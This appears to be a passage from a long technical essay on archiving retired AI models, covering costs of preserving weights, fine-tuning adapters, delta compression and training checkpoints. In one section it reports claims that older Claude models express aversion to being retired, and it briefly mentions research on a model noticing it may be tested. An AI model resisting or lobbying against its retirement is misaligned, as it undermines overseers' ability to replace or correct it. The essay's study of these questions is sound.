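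Elon Musk's company xAI has gone further than Google and OpenAI by publishing former flagship models. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and those of Grok 2, which it had already replaced with newer models, in August 2025. Grok 2's licence restricts how people may use it. Releasing old models this way is close to what the GPT-4o campaigners want from OpenAI. Meta published the weights of its Llama models when it launched them, so anyone who downloaded one can keep it whatever Meta decides.

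Most leading Chinese developers also publish weights, including DeepSeek. In September 2026 the company announced that it would stop serving V4 Pro, according to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026). From midday on 14 September, Beijing time, its service would send every request for V4 Pro to the smaller V4.1 Flash. Customers' software would keep working, at a lower price, but V4.1 Flash would produce the answers under the old name. Someone who kept records of those conversations could easily attribute them to the wrong weights.

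V4 Pro remains available to anyone with enough hardware because DeepSeek had already published it. Moonshot AI and Alibaba have likewise published Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. But these companies do not publish every model. In 2025, Alibaba offered Qwen2.5-Max only as an online service. Whether such a model stays available depends on its developer, as with Claude or GPT-4o.

### Why published weights survive

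When a developer publishes a model's weights, every full download is an exact copy. The people and companies who hold these copies don't need to coordinate, and few think of themselves as archivists. People usually run such models through the company that released them, through third parties, or on their own machines (Marble, 2026, *There is minimal downside to switching to open models*), and each option requires someone to hold the weights.

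Many carelessly kept copies of a model can be safer than a few carefully kept ones. Suppose a company keeps three copies, each with a 5% chance of being lost over twenty years. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If 50 strangers each keep a copy instead, and each has an 80% chance of losing or deleting it in the same period, the chance that all 50 disappear is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000.

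Independence makes a larger difference than you would expect from these figures. The company owns all three of its copies, so all three could be lost at once if it went bankrupt, received a court order or changed its mind. The 50 strangers live under different governments and use different equipment, but they are not fully independent. Many people delete a model when a better one comes out, and many rely on one website, Hugging Face, to host the files instead of keeping their own copies. An archivist who wants a particular model is therefore safer downloading it while it is still popular.

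Developers have found it hard to take back a published model. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 and withdrew it almost immediately, saying they had skipped a required safety test. Other people had already downloaded it, and they put it back online. Later that year Runway, one of the companies behind the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed its copy from Hugging Face, and users turned to copies elsewhere.

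Losses of closed models are much harder to document. A developer that deletes a retired model doesn't have to announce it, and outsiders can see only that access has ended, not whether the weights still exist. This is why campaigners ask for explicit promises. The lack of well-known deletions is therefore only weak evidence that developers keep their old weights.

### Is storage without access enough?

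Even a perfectly reliable archive would not satisfy some of Anthropic's critics. Tessera and Janus compare a retired model to a dead author, whose books remain but who cannot answer new questions. A model's past answers also survive, but it can produce new ones only when someone runs its weights. Tessera and Janus also say that an old model lets researchers see how an idea looked before the debate over it was settled, which no later model can do once the outcome is in its training data.

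*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) argues that retiring models disregards what they express. Starlight wrote the essay on behalf of Anima Labs, but the group's founders did not review the published version. The essay reports that many models, especially older Claude models, show strong aversion to being retired. Claude Opus 4, for example, describes "a tightening" at the thought of its conversations ending. Newer models show significantly less aversion, and Starlight suspects that they are adapting to an unhealthy relationship with their developer in a way that harms them.

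The decline is hard to interpret. Anthropic says it tries to train models to relate to retirement more positively, so newer models would probably object less whether the training changed their attitudes or only what they say. Interviews alone can't easily distinguish the two. Mowshowitz's point about context also applies, since a model adapts to a conversation that invites it to examine its own reaction, as it does to other settings.

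Anthropic has responded to demands for access to retired models by saying that the cost and complexity of keeping models public grow roughly in line with the number of models. *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, its support page for users who lose a model, says Anthropic would like to keep past models public but currently can't because of maintenance and limited capacity.

Mowshowitz accepts that keeping old models available is costly. Engineers have to keep each model compatible with the company's changing systems. The company also needs machines to run it, and must either keep the model loaded, which is expensive, or load it on request, which is slow. He says he does not know the total cost to within a factor of ten.

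The hardware for minimal access looks affordable. At the earlier estimate of $110,000 a year for an eight-GPU server, one server for each of the 20 retired versions would cost $2.2 million a year. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was about 4,500 times as much. But a model on a single server would go offline whenever the server failed, and the server could not handle many users. A large model might need two servers, and the estimate excludes the cost of engineers.

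Tessera and Janus agree that software and complexity account for most of the cost. They argue that an old model needs fewer machines as its users leave, and that Amazon could take on much of the remaining burden. Amazon sells dedicated capacity that customers pay for in advance, and it can start the machines from a stored image with little work by Anthropic. They also point out that when Anthropic retired Sonnet 3.6, the model was still busier than many newer ones on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, and they think it was making money.

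That argument leaves out other uses of the hardware. An old model can cover its own costs and still earn less than a new one would on the same machines. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and in 2026 it was paying high prices for short-term computing. A model with few users needs less hardware, but it still needs at least one loaded copy and roughly as much maintenance as before.

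Tessera and Janus would prefer that developers retire a model only when demand falls below a sustainable level, or hand it to a foundation or an internal team that specialises in little-used models. Handing weights to a foundation would require Anthropic to trust it with trade secrets. The company already trusts Amazon and Google to run its models, so the difficulty is contracts and security more than principle. Publishing the weights would remove the burden entirely, but Mowshowitz considers that an unreasonable request because of the trade secrets. Janus also has reservations. In the exchange Mowshowitz quotes, Janus asks whether people would want their own brains open-sourced, and reports that Opus 3 is very worried about corrupted versions of itself.

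Mowshowitz would settle for slower and more expensive access to the major models, offered as a gesture of goodwill and for research. Users who care about an old model may well accept a higher price or a delay of several minutes. Relaxing those standards would let one set of machines serve several models in turn. Anthropic's arrangement for Opus 3 already works partly this way, since software developers have to apply. The company hopes to make past models public again "at some point", but has set no date.

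## Could every fine-tuned version be kept?

Anthropic has retired about 20 model versions, whereas customers, companies and hobbyists have made millions of fine-tuned models. Hugging Face's *Models* page, the catalogue of the largest public repository, listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026, nearly all of them modified versions of other models. Storing one copy of each would cost roughly $5 million to $12 million a year at the reference price of $12 per terabyte, which a large company could afford. The versions that customers make on commercial platforms would probably cost much less to keep, but they are easier to lose, because customers usually can't copy them and the platforms normally stop running them after retiring the base model.

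### How small an adapter is

The translation agency's version of Ana's model was an adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so for a 2-trillion-parameter model it would have produced a complete new file of 4 terabytes.

Most adapters use a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model holds most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning in effect adds a second matrix of the same size to each one. With LoRA, the added matrix must be the product of two thin ones, which *S-LoRA* (2023) writes as

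*W′ = W + AB*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *A* has *d* rows but only *r* columns, and *B* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r* is the adapter's rank. The file holds *dr* numbers for *A* and *rk* for *B*, or *r(d + k)* in total, where a complete set of changes would need *dk*. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix at rank 16:

- complete changes: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers
- adapter: 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers

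The adapter needs about 0.4% as many. Doubling the rank doubles its size. Some developers use a rank below 16. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), for example, uses a rank of 8.

*LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports training up to 10,000 times fewer parameters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At that limit, there are 17.5 million numbers to store, or 35 megabytes at 16 bits each, and three copies would cost about a tenth of a cent a year. For a 2-trillion-parameter model, an adapter with 0.4% as many numbers takes up 16 gigabytes, and three copies cost 58 cents a year. According to *S-LoRA*, people had made hundreds of thousands of adapters by 2023. Storing three copies of half a million adapters, at 100 megabytes each, would cost $1,800 a year.

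An adapter is useless without its exact base model, because it contains only corrections to that model's weights. Another model with matrices of the same size might load the agency's adapter without an error message, but the corrections would be unrelated to what its weights had learned. A slightly different release of the right model might work to some extent, but it would not be the version the agency used. The base model's name is not enough to identify it, because companies sometimes change a model and keep its name, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro. A careful archivist would store a checksum of the base model with each adapter. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes.

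Some developers merge the adapter into the base by carrying out the addition and saving the result. This makes the model slightly simpler to run, but the agency would have to store 4 terabytes instead of 16 gigabytes. The computer also rounds each sum to 16 bits, so nobody can recover *A* and *B* exactly from the merged file.

### Storing a complete version as a difference

Complete versions are the larger problem. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) looked at 2,307 models on a public leaderboard and found that fewer than 20% were reported to have used LoRA alone. It also cites evidence that full fine-tuning works better for mathematics and programming. The LoRA paper found that adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning, but it tested older models on other tasks.

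An archive can save space by storing only how each fine-tuned version differs from its base model, because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. *ZipLLM* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with their base and found most differences at or near zero. The differences between Llama and Mistral models were much larger, even though their designs are almost identical, so this method depends on finding a closely related model.

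Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.0130 to 0.0131. The program stores the new version in three steps:

1. It pairs each weight with the one in the same position in the base. In the most common 16-bit format, the computer stores this pair as 0 01111000 1010101 and 0 01111000 1010111.
2. It subtracts one from the other, bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The result is 0 00000000 0000010.
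3. It compresses the results for all the weights together. Long runs of zeros shrink to short codes.

The archivist can recover the exact version by flipping the marked bits in the base. ZipLLM uses this method after storing only one copy of any identical *tensors* (named blocks of weights, such as a single matrix). It reduced the total size of a sample of 1,742 models by 49.5%.

ZipLLM works best when the base model for each version is known, but uploaders often don't state it. In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found usable information about the base for only 25.8% of the 2.75 million models on Hugging Face in March 2026. The official base also isn't always the best match. For five versions of a small Qwen model, storing differences from the official base saved 29% of the space, while storing differences from each version's closest relative saved 47%.

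TensorDex makes this choice separately for every tensor. It computes an 8-kilobyte fingerprint of each one, predicts from the fingerprints how well any two would compress together, and stores the tensor as a difference from the best match, which may belong to a different model. Lan and colleagues tested several lossless methods on 2,890 models that took up 40.11 terabytes:

| Method | Space saved | Three copies, per year |
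|---|---|---|
| No compression | 0% | $1,444 |
| ZipNN (each model by itself) | 33.3% | $963 |
| FM-Delta (base known for about a quarter of the models) | 37.1% | $908 |
| ZipLLM | 53.4% | $673 |
| TensorDex, fast setting | 65.1% | $504 |
| TensorDex, compact setting | 70.5% | $426 |

The percentages exclude savings from removing exact duplicates, which the researchers had already taken out of the original 44.86 terabytes. With those included, the compact setting saves about 74%. The savings would probably be smaller across all of Hugging Face, because the sample came from popular model families, where closely related models are easy to find.

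For an archive of 2,890 models, the best method saves only about $1,000 a year, and it makes the files depend on one another. If the archive loses a base tensor, it also loses every tensor stored as a difference from that base. TensorDex limits the damage by storing each difference relative to one tensor that it keeps whole, which avoids long chains of differences. An archivist using it would still want extra copies of the base tensors.

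### Smaller files that only approximate the model

Other methods save far more space by giving up exact recovery. BitDelta subtracts the base from the fine-tuned version and keeps one bit per weight, which records only whether the weight went up or down. It also keeps one number per matrix, which starts as the average size of the changes. It then adjusts these numbers on a small sample of text until the compressed model's outputs are close to those of the fine-tuned one. The stored difference is less than a tenth the size of a complete version. For a 2-trillion-parameter model, it would be about a quarter of a terabyte, and storing three copies would cost $9 a year instead of $144.

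Liu and colleagues tested BitDelta on 17 fine-tuned models. The chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 22.7 on a school mathematics test before compression and 20.2 after it, while the base model scored 13.6. Its score on a test of truthfulness fell only from 45.3 to 45.0. They also tried converting the difference between the chat and base models into a rank-16 adapter, but the mathematics score fell to 5.1, well below the base model's, because full fine-tuning spreads its changes too widely for such an adapter to capture.

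Several other methods combine similar ideas. DeltaZip drops some of the changes and rounds the rest. Delta-CoMe, as *Skill Weaving* (2026) describes it, splits the difference into components and gives more bits to the larger ones. *D-QRELO* (2026) rounds the difference and then stores a low-rank correction for what the rounding missed. It also gives a simple formula for the space that one base and *K* compressed versions need together:

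*total = (1 + ρK) × size of one model*

Here *ρ* is the compressed size of the difference between a fine-tuned version and its base, as a fraction of the size of a complete model. If the difference is stored at one bit per weight instead of 16, *ρ* is 1/16, and a hundred versions plus their base take up as much space as 7.25 complete models.

These results mostly measure ability. Two models can get the same score on a mathematics test and still write to Ana quite differently, and someone who wants to preserve a particular version may care about how it writes. Wang and colleagues report that Hugging Face told them lossy compression was not acceptable for stored models. But for an archivist who can't afford exact copies, a one-bit version of the difference from the base model is much better than nothing.

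### What all of Hugging Face would cost

Lan and colleagues put Hugging Face's total storage, including datasets, at more than 76 petabytes at the end of 2025. On 2 June 2026, the company's chief technology officer announced that the total had doubled in five months and would pass one exabyte before the end of the year (Chaumond, 2026).

These figures are inconsistent. Doubling 76 petabytes gives 152, and seven more months at the same pace gives about 400, well short of the 1,000 in an exabyte. The two counts may differ in how they treat private files or duplicates. Forecasts also give some reason for distrust, since Wang and colleagues predicted in 2025 that models alone would pass an exabyte by the end of that year. A fair range for the total at the end of 2026 seems to be 0.4 to 1 exabyte. One copy would then cost $4.8 million to $12 million a year, and three copies $14.4 million to $36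 million. Even the highest figure is below the $40 million a year that Anthropic would spend under Bostrom and Shulman's 0.1% rule.

According to Lan and colleagues, fine-tuned versions take up 99.1% of the space used by models on the site. If the whole exabyte were models, the base models would fill only about 9 petabytes, and storing one copy would cost about $108,000 a year. Any rescue effort should save the base models first, because every adapter and stored difference depends on a base model.

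Some of the remaining data is duplicated. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* guide explains that the site cuts files into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and stores identical chunks once, even when they belong to different users. This saves space on repeated uploads but less on complete fine-tuned versions, because each chunk holds about 32,000 weights and a small change to any one of them creates a new chunk.

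A few accounts also hold a large share of the data. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025) reports 6.1 petabytes in one account, mradermacher, and 1.7 petabytes in another. Together they held 39% of the 20 petabytes the company had moved to its new storage system by then. Mradermacher mainly publishes quantized copies of other people's models, often in many sizes. An archive short of money could leave out most of these copies and keep the originals and the quantization software, though it might not be able to reproduce the copies exactly.

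For now Hugging Face pays much of the cost, and its users decide what to delete. Uploads count against each account's quota, according to Hugging Face's *Storage limits* page. Its *Changelog* lists extra public storage starting at $12 per terabyte per month, twelve times the reference price. At that rate, a hobbyist would pay $576 a year to store a complete version of a 2-trillion-parameter model.

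### What happens on commercial platforms

A company that fine-tunes a closed model through OpenAI or a cloud provider normally doesn't receive the resulting file. If the translation agency worked this way, its adapter would be stored on the provider's servers, and a copy would be useless to the agency without the secret base weights.

Providers differ in how they treat unused fine-tuned models. Microsoft stores them at no charge and bills by the hour only while a model is ready to answer requests. If nobody uses a model for 15 days, Microsoft takes it out of service but keeps the file, and the customer can start it again. Amazon's Bedrock service charges a monthly storage fee whether or not anyone uses the model. Binadox's *FinOps Strategy*, a guide from a company that sells cost-control software, calls idle custom models a form of waste, so a customer trying to cut costs has a reason to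 delete them. OpenAI has no defined retention period, according to a reply in the forum thread *How long are fine tuned models retained?*, and customers can delete their models themselves.

When customers leave altogether, providers usually delete their fine-tuned models. Amazon, for example, permanently closes an account 90 days after the customer shuts it and then deletes the contents. Many customers would want this, since they may have trained their models on confidential documents.

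The largest losses of access come when a provider retires the base model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their bases. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 still available to software developers are due to stop on 14 January 2027. Existing customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January, so a version made on 5 January would work for nine days. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown. *Fine-Tune Orphan* (2026), on the personal blog tianpan.co, reports that every fine-tuned version of OpenAI's older Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci models stopped responding on 4 January 2024. It also reports that Google cut off production use without a grace period when it closed its PaLM service in August 2024.

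Microsoft has given customers more time with the same OpenAI models. It retires fine-tuned versions in two phases, ending new training first and use later. In 2025 it promised to keep fine-tuned GPT-4o running after the base model had retired, because many customers had no time to retrain and test a replacement. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the company's blog, says that Microsoft also extended new training for current customers, hundreds of whom had used such versions. A provider can evidently run customers' versions beyond the normal retirement date if enough customers pay.

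According to AWS's *Model lifecycle* page, Amazon gives either six months' or 45 days' notice before removing newer models. Customers can keep using versions they have already made during that period, but they may lose access after 15 days of inactivity. After the notice period, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's developer. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* page lists Llama 3.1 405B as removed in July 2026 and Claude 3 Haiku as removed from most regions in September.

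A customer who kept the training data for a removed Llama version could make a similar one elsewhere, because anyone can still download the Llama base, but only Anthropic can supply the base for a customized Haiku. Anthropic's promise to keep its publicly released models probably doesn't cover a customer's private version.

The retirement rules at OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon don't specify whether the provider erases the customer's file afterwards. Keeping the file would be cheap if it is an adapter. Microsoft uses LoRA to fine-tune OpenAI's models, and other providers have the same reasons to. A million customer adapters of 16 gigabytes each would fill 16 petabytes, and storing three copies would cost $576,000 a year. Getting permission would be harder, because the adapters belong to customers who may want them deleted. OpenAI already emails affected customers before it retires a model,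 and it could use that email to ask whether it may archive their version with the base model.

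## Could the checkpoints from training be kept?

Developers save many intermediate states of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Keeping the weights from 1,000 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would cost about $24,000 a year, roughly 0.2% of what training the model might cost. Developers often delete most checkpoints anyway, because they saved them mainly in case a machine failed.

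### Why training saves checkpoints

Training a large model uses thousands of GPUs working in step, so one broken GPU can stop the whole run. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. After each interruption, the run could resume from the latest checkpoint.

Lablup, which makes software for managing computing clusters, studied the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on 480 GPUs. Its runs broke off about every 56 hours. Saving too often wastes computing time, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If each save takes time *δ*, failures come every *M* hours on average and the developer saves every *T* hours, the run loses a fraction *δ/T* of its time to saving. It loses about *T/2M* to repeated work, because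 an average failure comes halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when

*T = √(2δM)*

Each save of Solar Open took about 18 seconds during the main phase, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. The operators saved every 2.2 hours and lost about 2.2% of their computing time instead of 1.3%.

Once a newer checkpoint is safely stored, the old one is no longer needed to recover from a failure. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Intel that keeps only two full checkpoints and always overwrites the older, so that one copy remains intact if the machine fails during a save. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps frequent small saves in the memory of each machine and its neighbour, and deletes them once a full copy has reached permanent storage.

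### What a full checkpoint holds

At each step, the training program works out a *gradient* for every weight, which shows how a small change to that weight would affect the model's errors. The most common method, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to decide how far to move it. Han and colleagues count 14 bytes per parameter:

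| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 |
| Running average of gradients | 4 |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 |
| **Total** | **14** |

Training needs the precise copy because many changes are too small for 16-bit numbers. If a step adds 0.000001 to a weight of 0.0130, the 16-bit version rounds back to its old value, so thousands of such steps would have no effect. A checkpoint also records the run's place in the training data and the state of its random-number generators, both of which take up little space.

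Other counts differ slightly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, or 12 bytes per parameter. That figure leaves out the working weights, which the program can recreate by rounding the precise copy. Solar Open's checkpoints were 1,295 gigabytes, or 12.7 bytes per parameter.

Running the model requires only the working weights, at 2 bytes per parameter, but sources disagree on whether training can continue from them alone. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls the optimizer state essential for a successful restart, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that training can become unstable without it. Vooturi and colleagues restarted from weights alone, with the optimizer's averages reset, and found no significant effect. Training can probably recover from the loss of the optimizer state in many cases, but it then follows a slightly different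 path.

### What 1,000 checkpoints would cost

For a model with a trillion parameters, a full checkpoint takes up 14 terabytes and the weights alone take up 2. At the reference price of $12 per terabyte per year, storing one full checkpoint costs $168 a year and storing only the weights costs $24. A thousand full checkpoints would fill 14 petabytes and cost $168,000 a year, while a thousand sets of weights would fill 2 petabytes and cost $24,000.

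Few developers publish the cost of training a model this large. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put their 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour, and cite $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3. A rule of thumb in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* allows an estimate for a larger one:

*operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens*

In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for each token add to the training compute. Suppose the trillion-parameter model uses 40 billion per token and trains on 36 trillion tokens, the figure Hugging Face gives for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Training then takes 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. An NVIDIA H100 GPU running at about 40% of its peak speed performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the run needs about 6 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $12 million, excluding salaries, experiments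 and failed attempts.

Storing 1,000 full checkpoints for a year would therefore cost 1.4% as much as the training run, and storing only their weights would cost 0.2%. If a developer applied Bostrom and Shulman's 0.1% rule to training, it would have $12,000, enough to store 500 sets of weights for one year, or about 15 indefinitely if storage prices kept pace with inflation and the fund earned 3% a year above inflation.

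The cost depends heavily on how often the developer saves. If the run takes a million steps over 60 days:

| Saved every | Checkpoints | Full, per year | Weights only, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps (14 hours) | 100 | $16,800 | $2,400 |
| 1,000 steps (1.4 hours) | 1,000 | $168,000 | $24,000 |
| 100 steps (9 minutes) | 10,000 | $1.68 million | $240,000 |
| 10 steps (52 seconds) | 100,000 | $16.8 million | $2.4 million |
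| 1 step (5 seconds) | 1,000,000 | $168 million | $24 million |

Keeping the full state at every step would cost 14 times as much per year as the whole training run did. It would also be too slow. The developer would have to write 14 terabytes every five seconds, but Solar Open's storage system can write at most 250 gigabytes a second, so each save would take almost a minute.

### What developers keep

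Solar Open's operators saved 523 checkpoints in 55 days, about 677 terabytes in total. The data on their storage system grew by about 510 terabytes over the same period, mainly because of checkpoints, so they evidently still had most of them at the end. They must have deleted some unless the system compressed the files. Archiving 510 terabytes would cost about $6,100 a year.

The fast storage used for training has limited space. Solar Open's system holds 2,252 terabytes. A trillion-parameter run that saved a full 14-terabyte checkpoint every two hours would fill it in two weeks, and its operators would then have to move old checkpoints to an archive or delete them. Moving them can be slow. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to later-stage training, measured about 50 megabytes a second on its network storage. At that speed, moving one checkpoint would take more than three days.

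A software setting often determines how many checkpoints are kept. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel* describes a tool that keeps every checkpoint by default, while *What Broke & Why* recommends a limit of two. The Intel system overwrites its full checkpoints but keeps the weights from every 1,000th step, so that training can return to an earlier point if it goes wrong.

Smaller teams make similar compromises. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes one program that copied the newest checkpoint off a rented machine about every two hours and another that archived a checkpoint every 10,000 steps. For much of the run, the first program did not copy the training logs, so the team had to copy them by hand. Three minutes after the final checkpoint arrived, the rented machine was no longer on the provider's list, and anything still on it would probably have been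 lost.

Some open projects publish their checkpoints. EleutherAI, a research group, released 154 for each of its Pythia models in 2023. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints* lists 118 from the main training of a 3-billion-parameter model and 10 from a later stage that trained it to handle longer texts. Those 128 sets of weights take up less than a terabyte and would cost about $9 a year to archive. Ettinger and colleagues say they released all the intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3.

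Researchers use these collections to find out when a model acquired a trait. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), for example, used 66 checkpoints of two small models to study where a model's statements about itself come from. Similar work on a large commercial model could help settle whether such statements are evidence of anything, but developers of closed models rarely publish even the number of checkpoints they keep.

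An archive also needs to record which checkpoint became the public model, since it may not be the last one. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that its developers trained to step 5,184, though they released the checkpoint from step 5,161.

### Reinforcement learning and discarded branches

After the main training, developers often use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each step takes longer because the model has to produce the attempts first. In *What Broke & Why*, a normal step took about 12 minutes, compared with five seconds in the example above, so saving every step is much more affordable.

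Ettinger and colleagues ran one such stage for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. If each step took 12 minutes, there were about 2,500 steps. The weights from every step would take up 160 terabytes and cost $1,900 a year to store. Saving only the parameters that changed would take less space. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts such saves at 5 to 20 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model, whose complete weights take up 140 gigabytes. The attempts are also instances, so someone who thinks individual conversations matter would also want to keep the text of the attempts.

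Developers also train many versions they never use. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates (settings for how far each step moves the weights) in one stage, and repeated other stages with different settings. They also ran two versions of a middle stage in parallel and merged them, so both contributed to the later model. Hugging Face trained test branches from intermediate checkpoints of SmolLM3 to compare training data. It had earlier abandoned its first main run after a trillion tokens because a random-seed mistake had given parts of the model the same starting values.

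Storing the final weights of a discarded branch costs the same as storing any other weights of the same size. The abandoned SmolLM3 run would cost 7 cents a year, and a developer with 100 discarded branches of a trillion-parameter model would pay $2,400 a year. The main difficulty is likely to be organisational, since someone has to notice that a branch has ended and save its weights before a colleague clears the disk.

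### Thinning and compressing the series

Dropping the optimizer state reduces each checkpoint to a seventh of its size. An archive can also keep fewer checkpoints, ideally spaced more closely at the start of a stage, when the model tends to change fastest. *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints*, a set of 20 from a repeat of one Olmo 3 stage, has saves at steps 500, 1,000 and 2,000 and wider gaps later. If the developer of the trillion-parameter model kept steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, plus the last, it would have 21 sets of weights and pay about $500 a year to store them.

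Compression saves more money here than for one finished model. The lossless tools that shrink 16-bit weights by about 30% would cut the $24,000 bill by $7,200. *BitSnap* (2025) reports shrinking the working weights by a factor of 16 and the optimizer state by a factor of 2. Because the optimizer state is much larger than the weights, a checkpoint that takes 14 bytes per parameter would still need about 6.

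Many of these tools are better suited to recovering from a crash than to an archive. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves only some of a model's layers each time and used up to 22.6 times less storage than a rival method. To restore a complete model, the program must combine layers from several saves, so the result may not match the model at any one moment. *ExCP* (2024) loses information by removing less important numbers from both the weights and the running averages. Other methods store only the changes since the last full checkpoint. Restoring a model then requires replaying those changes in order, and losing one set can make the later ones useless. An archivist would do better to keep fewer checkpoints and store each one in full.

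### Training the model again

A developer could also delete the checkpoints and keep what it needs to repeat the training: the starting weights, the data in its original order, the random seeds and the code. Storing 36 trillion tokens at four bytes each takes 144 terabytes and costs about $1,700 a year, roughly as much as ten full checkpoints. The developer might not have the right to keep all that text indefinitely.

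A training run can be repeated exactly under controlled conditions. *LoopTitan* (2026) describes a test on 16 GPUs in which one run took eight steps without a break, while another stopped after four and resumed from a checkpoint. The two runs' weights and optimizer states matched exactly. A full checkpoint can therefore hold everything needed to continue training, but this short test does not show that a long run would repeat exactly on different equipment years later.

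Long training runs usually diverge from each other because computers round each result, which makes the order of additions matter. If a computer keeps only four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Thousands of GPUs combining their gradients may add them in a different order each time. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step starts from the result of the one before. Software can keep the order the same, but this often slows training.

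Ai2, the American non-profit behind Olmo, ran into this problem when it wanted more early checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. It repeated the first 37,000 steps from the original starting weights, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. In *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, Ai2 warns that the new checkpoints "aren't identical to the original run" and may perform slightly differently. Both runs have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so researchers can measure the difference.

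Others have also filled gaps this way. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* repeated the first 100 steps of an Olmo 3 stage, with the data in the original order, to study when the model began to mention that it might be in a test. The repeat behind the set of 20 Olmo checkpoints was judged successful because another language model rated its answers as similar to the official version's. Similar answers are good enough for much research, but they don't establish that the weights match.

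Rerunning training from the same data and seeds gives the exact re-derivation that Bostrom and Shulman describe only if the developer prepared for it and the old hardware and software still behave the same way. Otherwise the result is a close replication, which they rank last. Repeating the whole run would cost $12 million, enough to keep 1,000 sets of weights for 500 years at today's price. Repeating the stretch between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would cost up to $12,000, which could make sense for recovering a few missing states.

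### Do abandoned branches matter less?

Tessera and Janus argue that most checkpoints matter less than released models because each checkpoint continues into the next. They concede that discarded branches end, but consider the loss small because a branch has had little effect on the world outside the training run. They place such losses on a scale from "a dream not remembered" to "a life lived and irreversibly lost", with the loss of a released model much closer to the second.

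The point about continuation doesn't apply to SmolLM3's abandoned run, because Hugging Face started again with new weights and nothing the first model had learned passed to the second. The only argument for caring less about the first model is that it had no contact with the world.

Suppose the developer of Ana's model trained four candidates with different learning rates and released the one with the best test scores. The other three might have translated her letters almost as well. If the released model had interests on the day training ended, before anyone had used it, the others presumably did too. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. They also list "frequent killing and replacement" among the features of AI training that would be extremely unethical if applied to humans.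 But they allow that relationships may affect moral status, which would give Tessera and Janus some support.

There is good reason to think that retiring a public model destroys more than dropping a branch does, because the model's users lose something too. But a branch's lack of users is a weaker reason to dismiss whatever the branch itself might have lost. Some branches also have more contact with people than others, since a developer's staff may work with one for weeks before dropping it.

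A developer can decide what to save without settling this question. If it keeps the checkpoint where each branch began, it risks losing only what the branch learned afterwards, and saving the checkpoint at the end of the branch preserves that too. Storing both checkpoints for 100 branches of a trillion-parameter model would cost at most $4,800 a year, and less if several branches began at the same checkpoint.

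## How large is the working state of a conversation?

Weights, checkpoints and branches don't store individual conversations. Someone who cares about the instance that translated Ana's letters would want to keep its working state, the key-value cache. Her conversation is 100,000 tokens long and takes up 0.4 megabytes as text. Its cache would take up about 52 gigabytes in one large model from 2024, but less than 0.1 gigabytes in a model released in September 2026. At the reference price of $12 per terabyte per year, storing one copy would cost 62 cents a year for the older model and a tenth of a cent for the newer one.

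### How the cache fills

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers. Suppose it has read "My grandmother wrote to her sister because" and the next token is "she". Each layer then does the following:

1. It takes in a long list of numbers that represents "she" at this stage.
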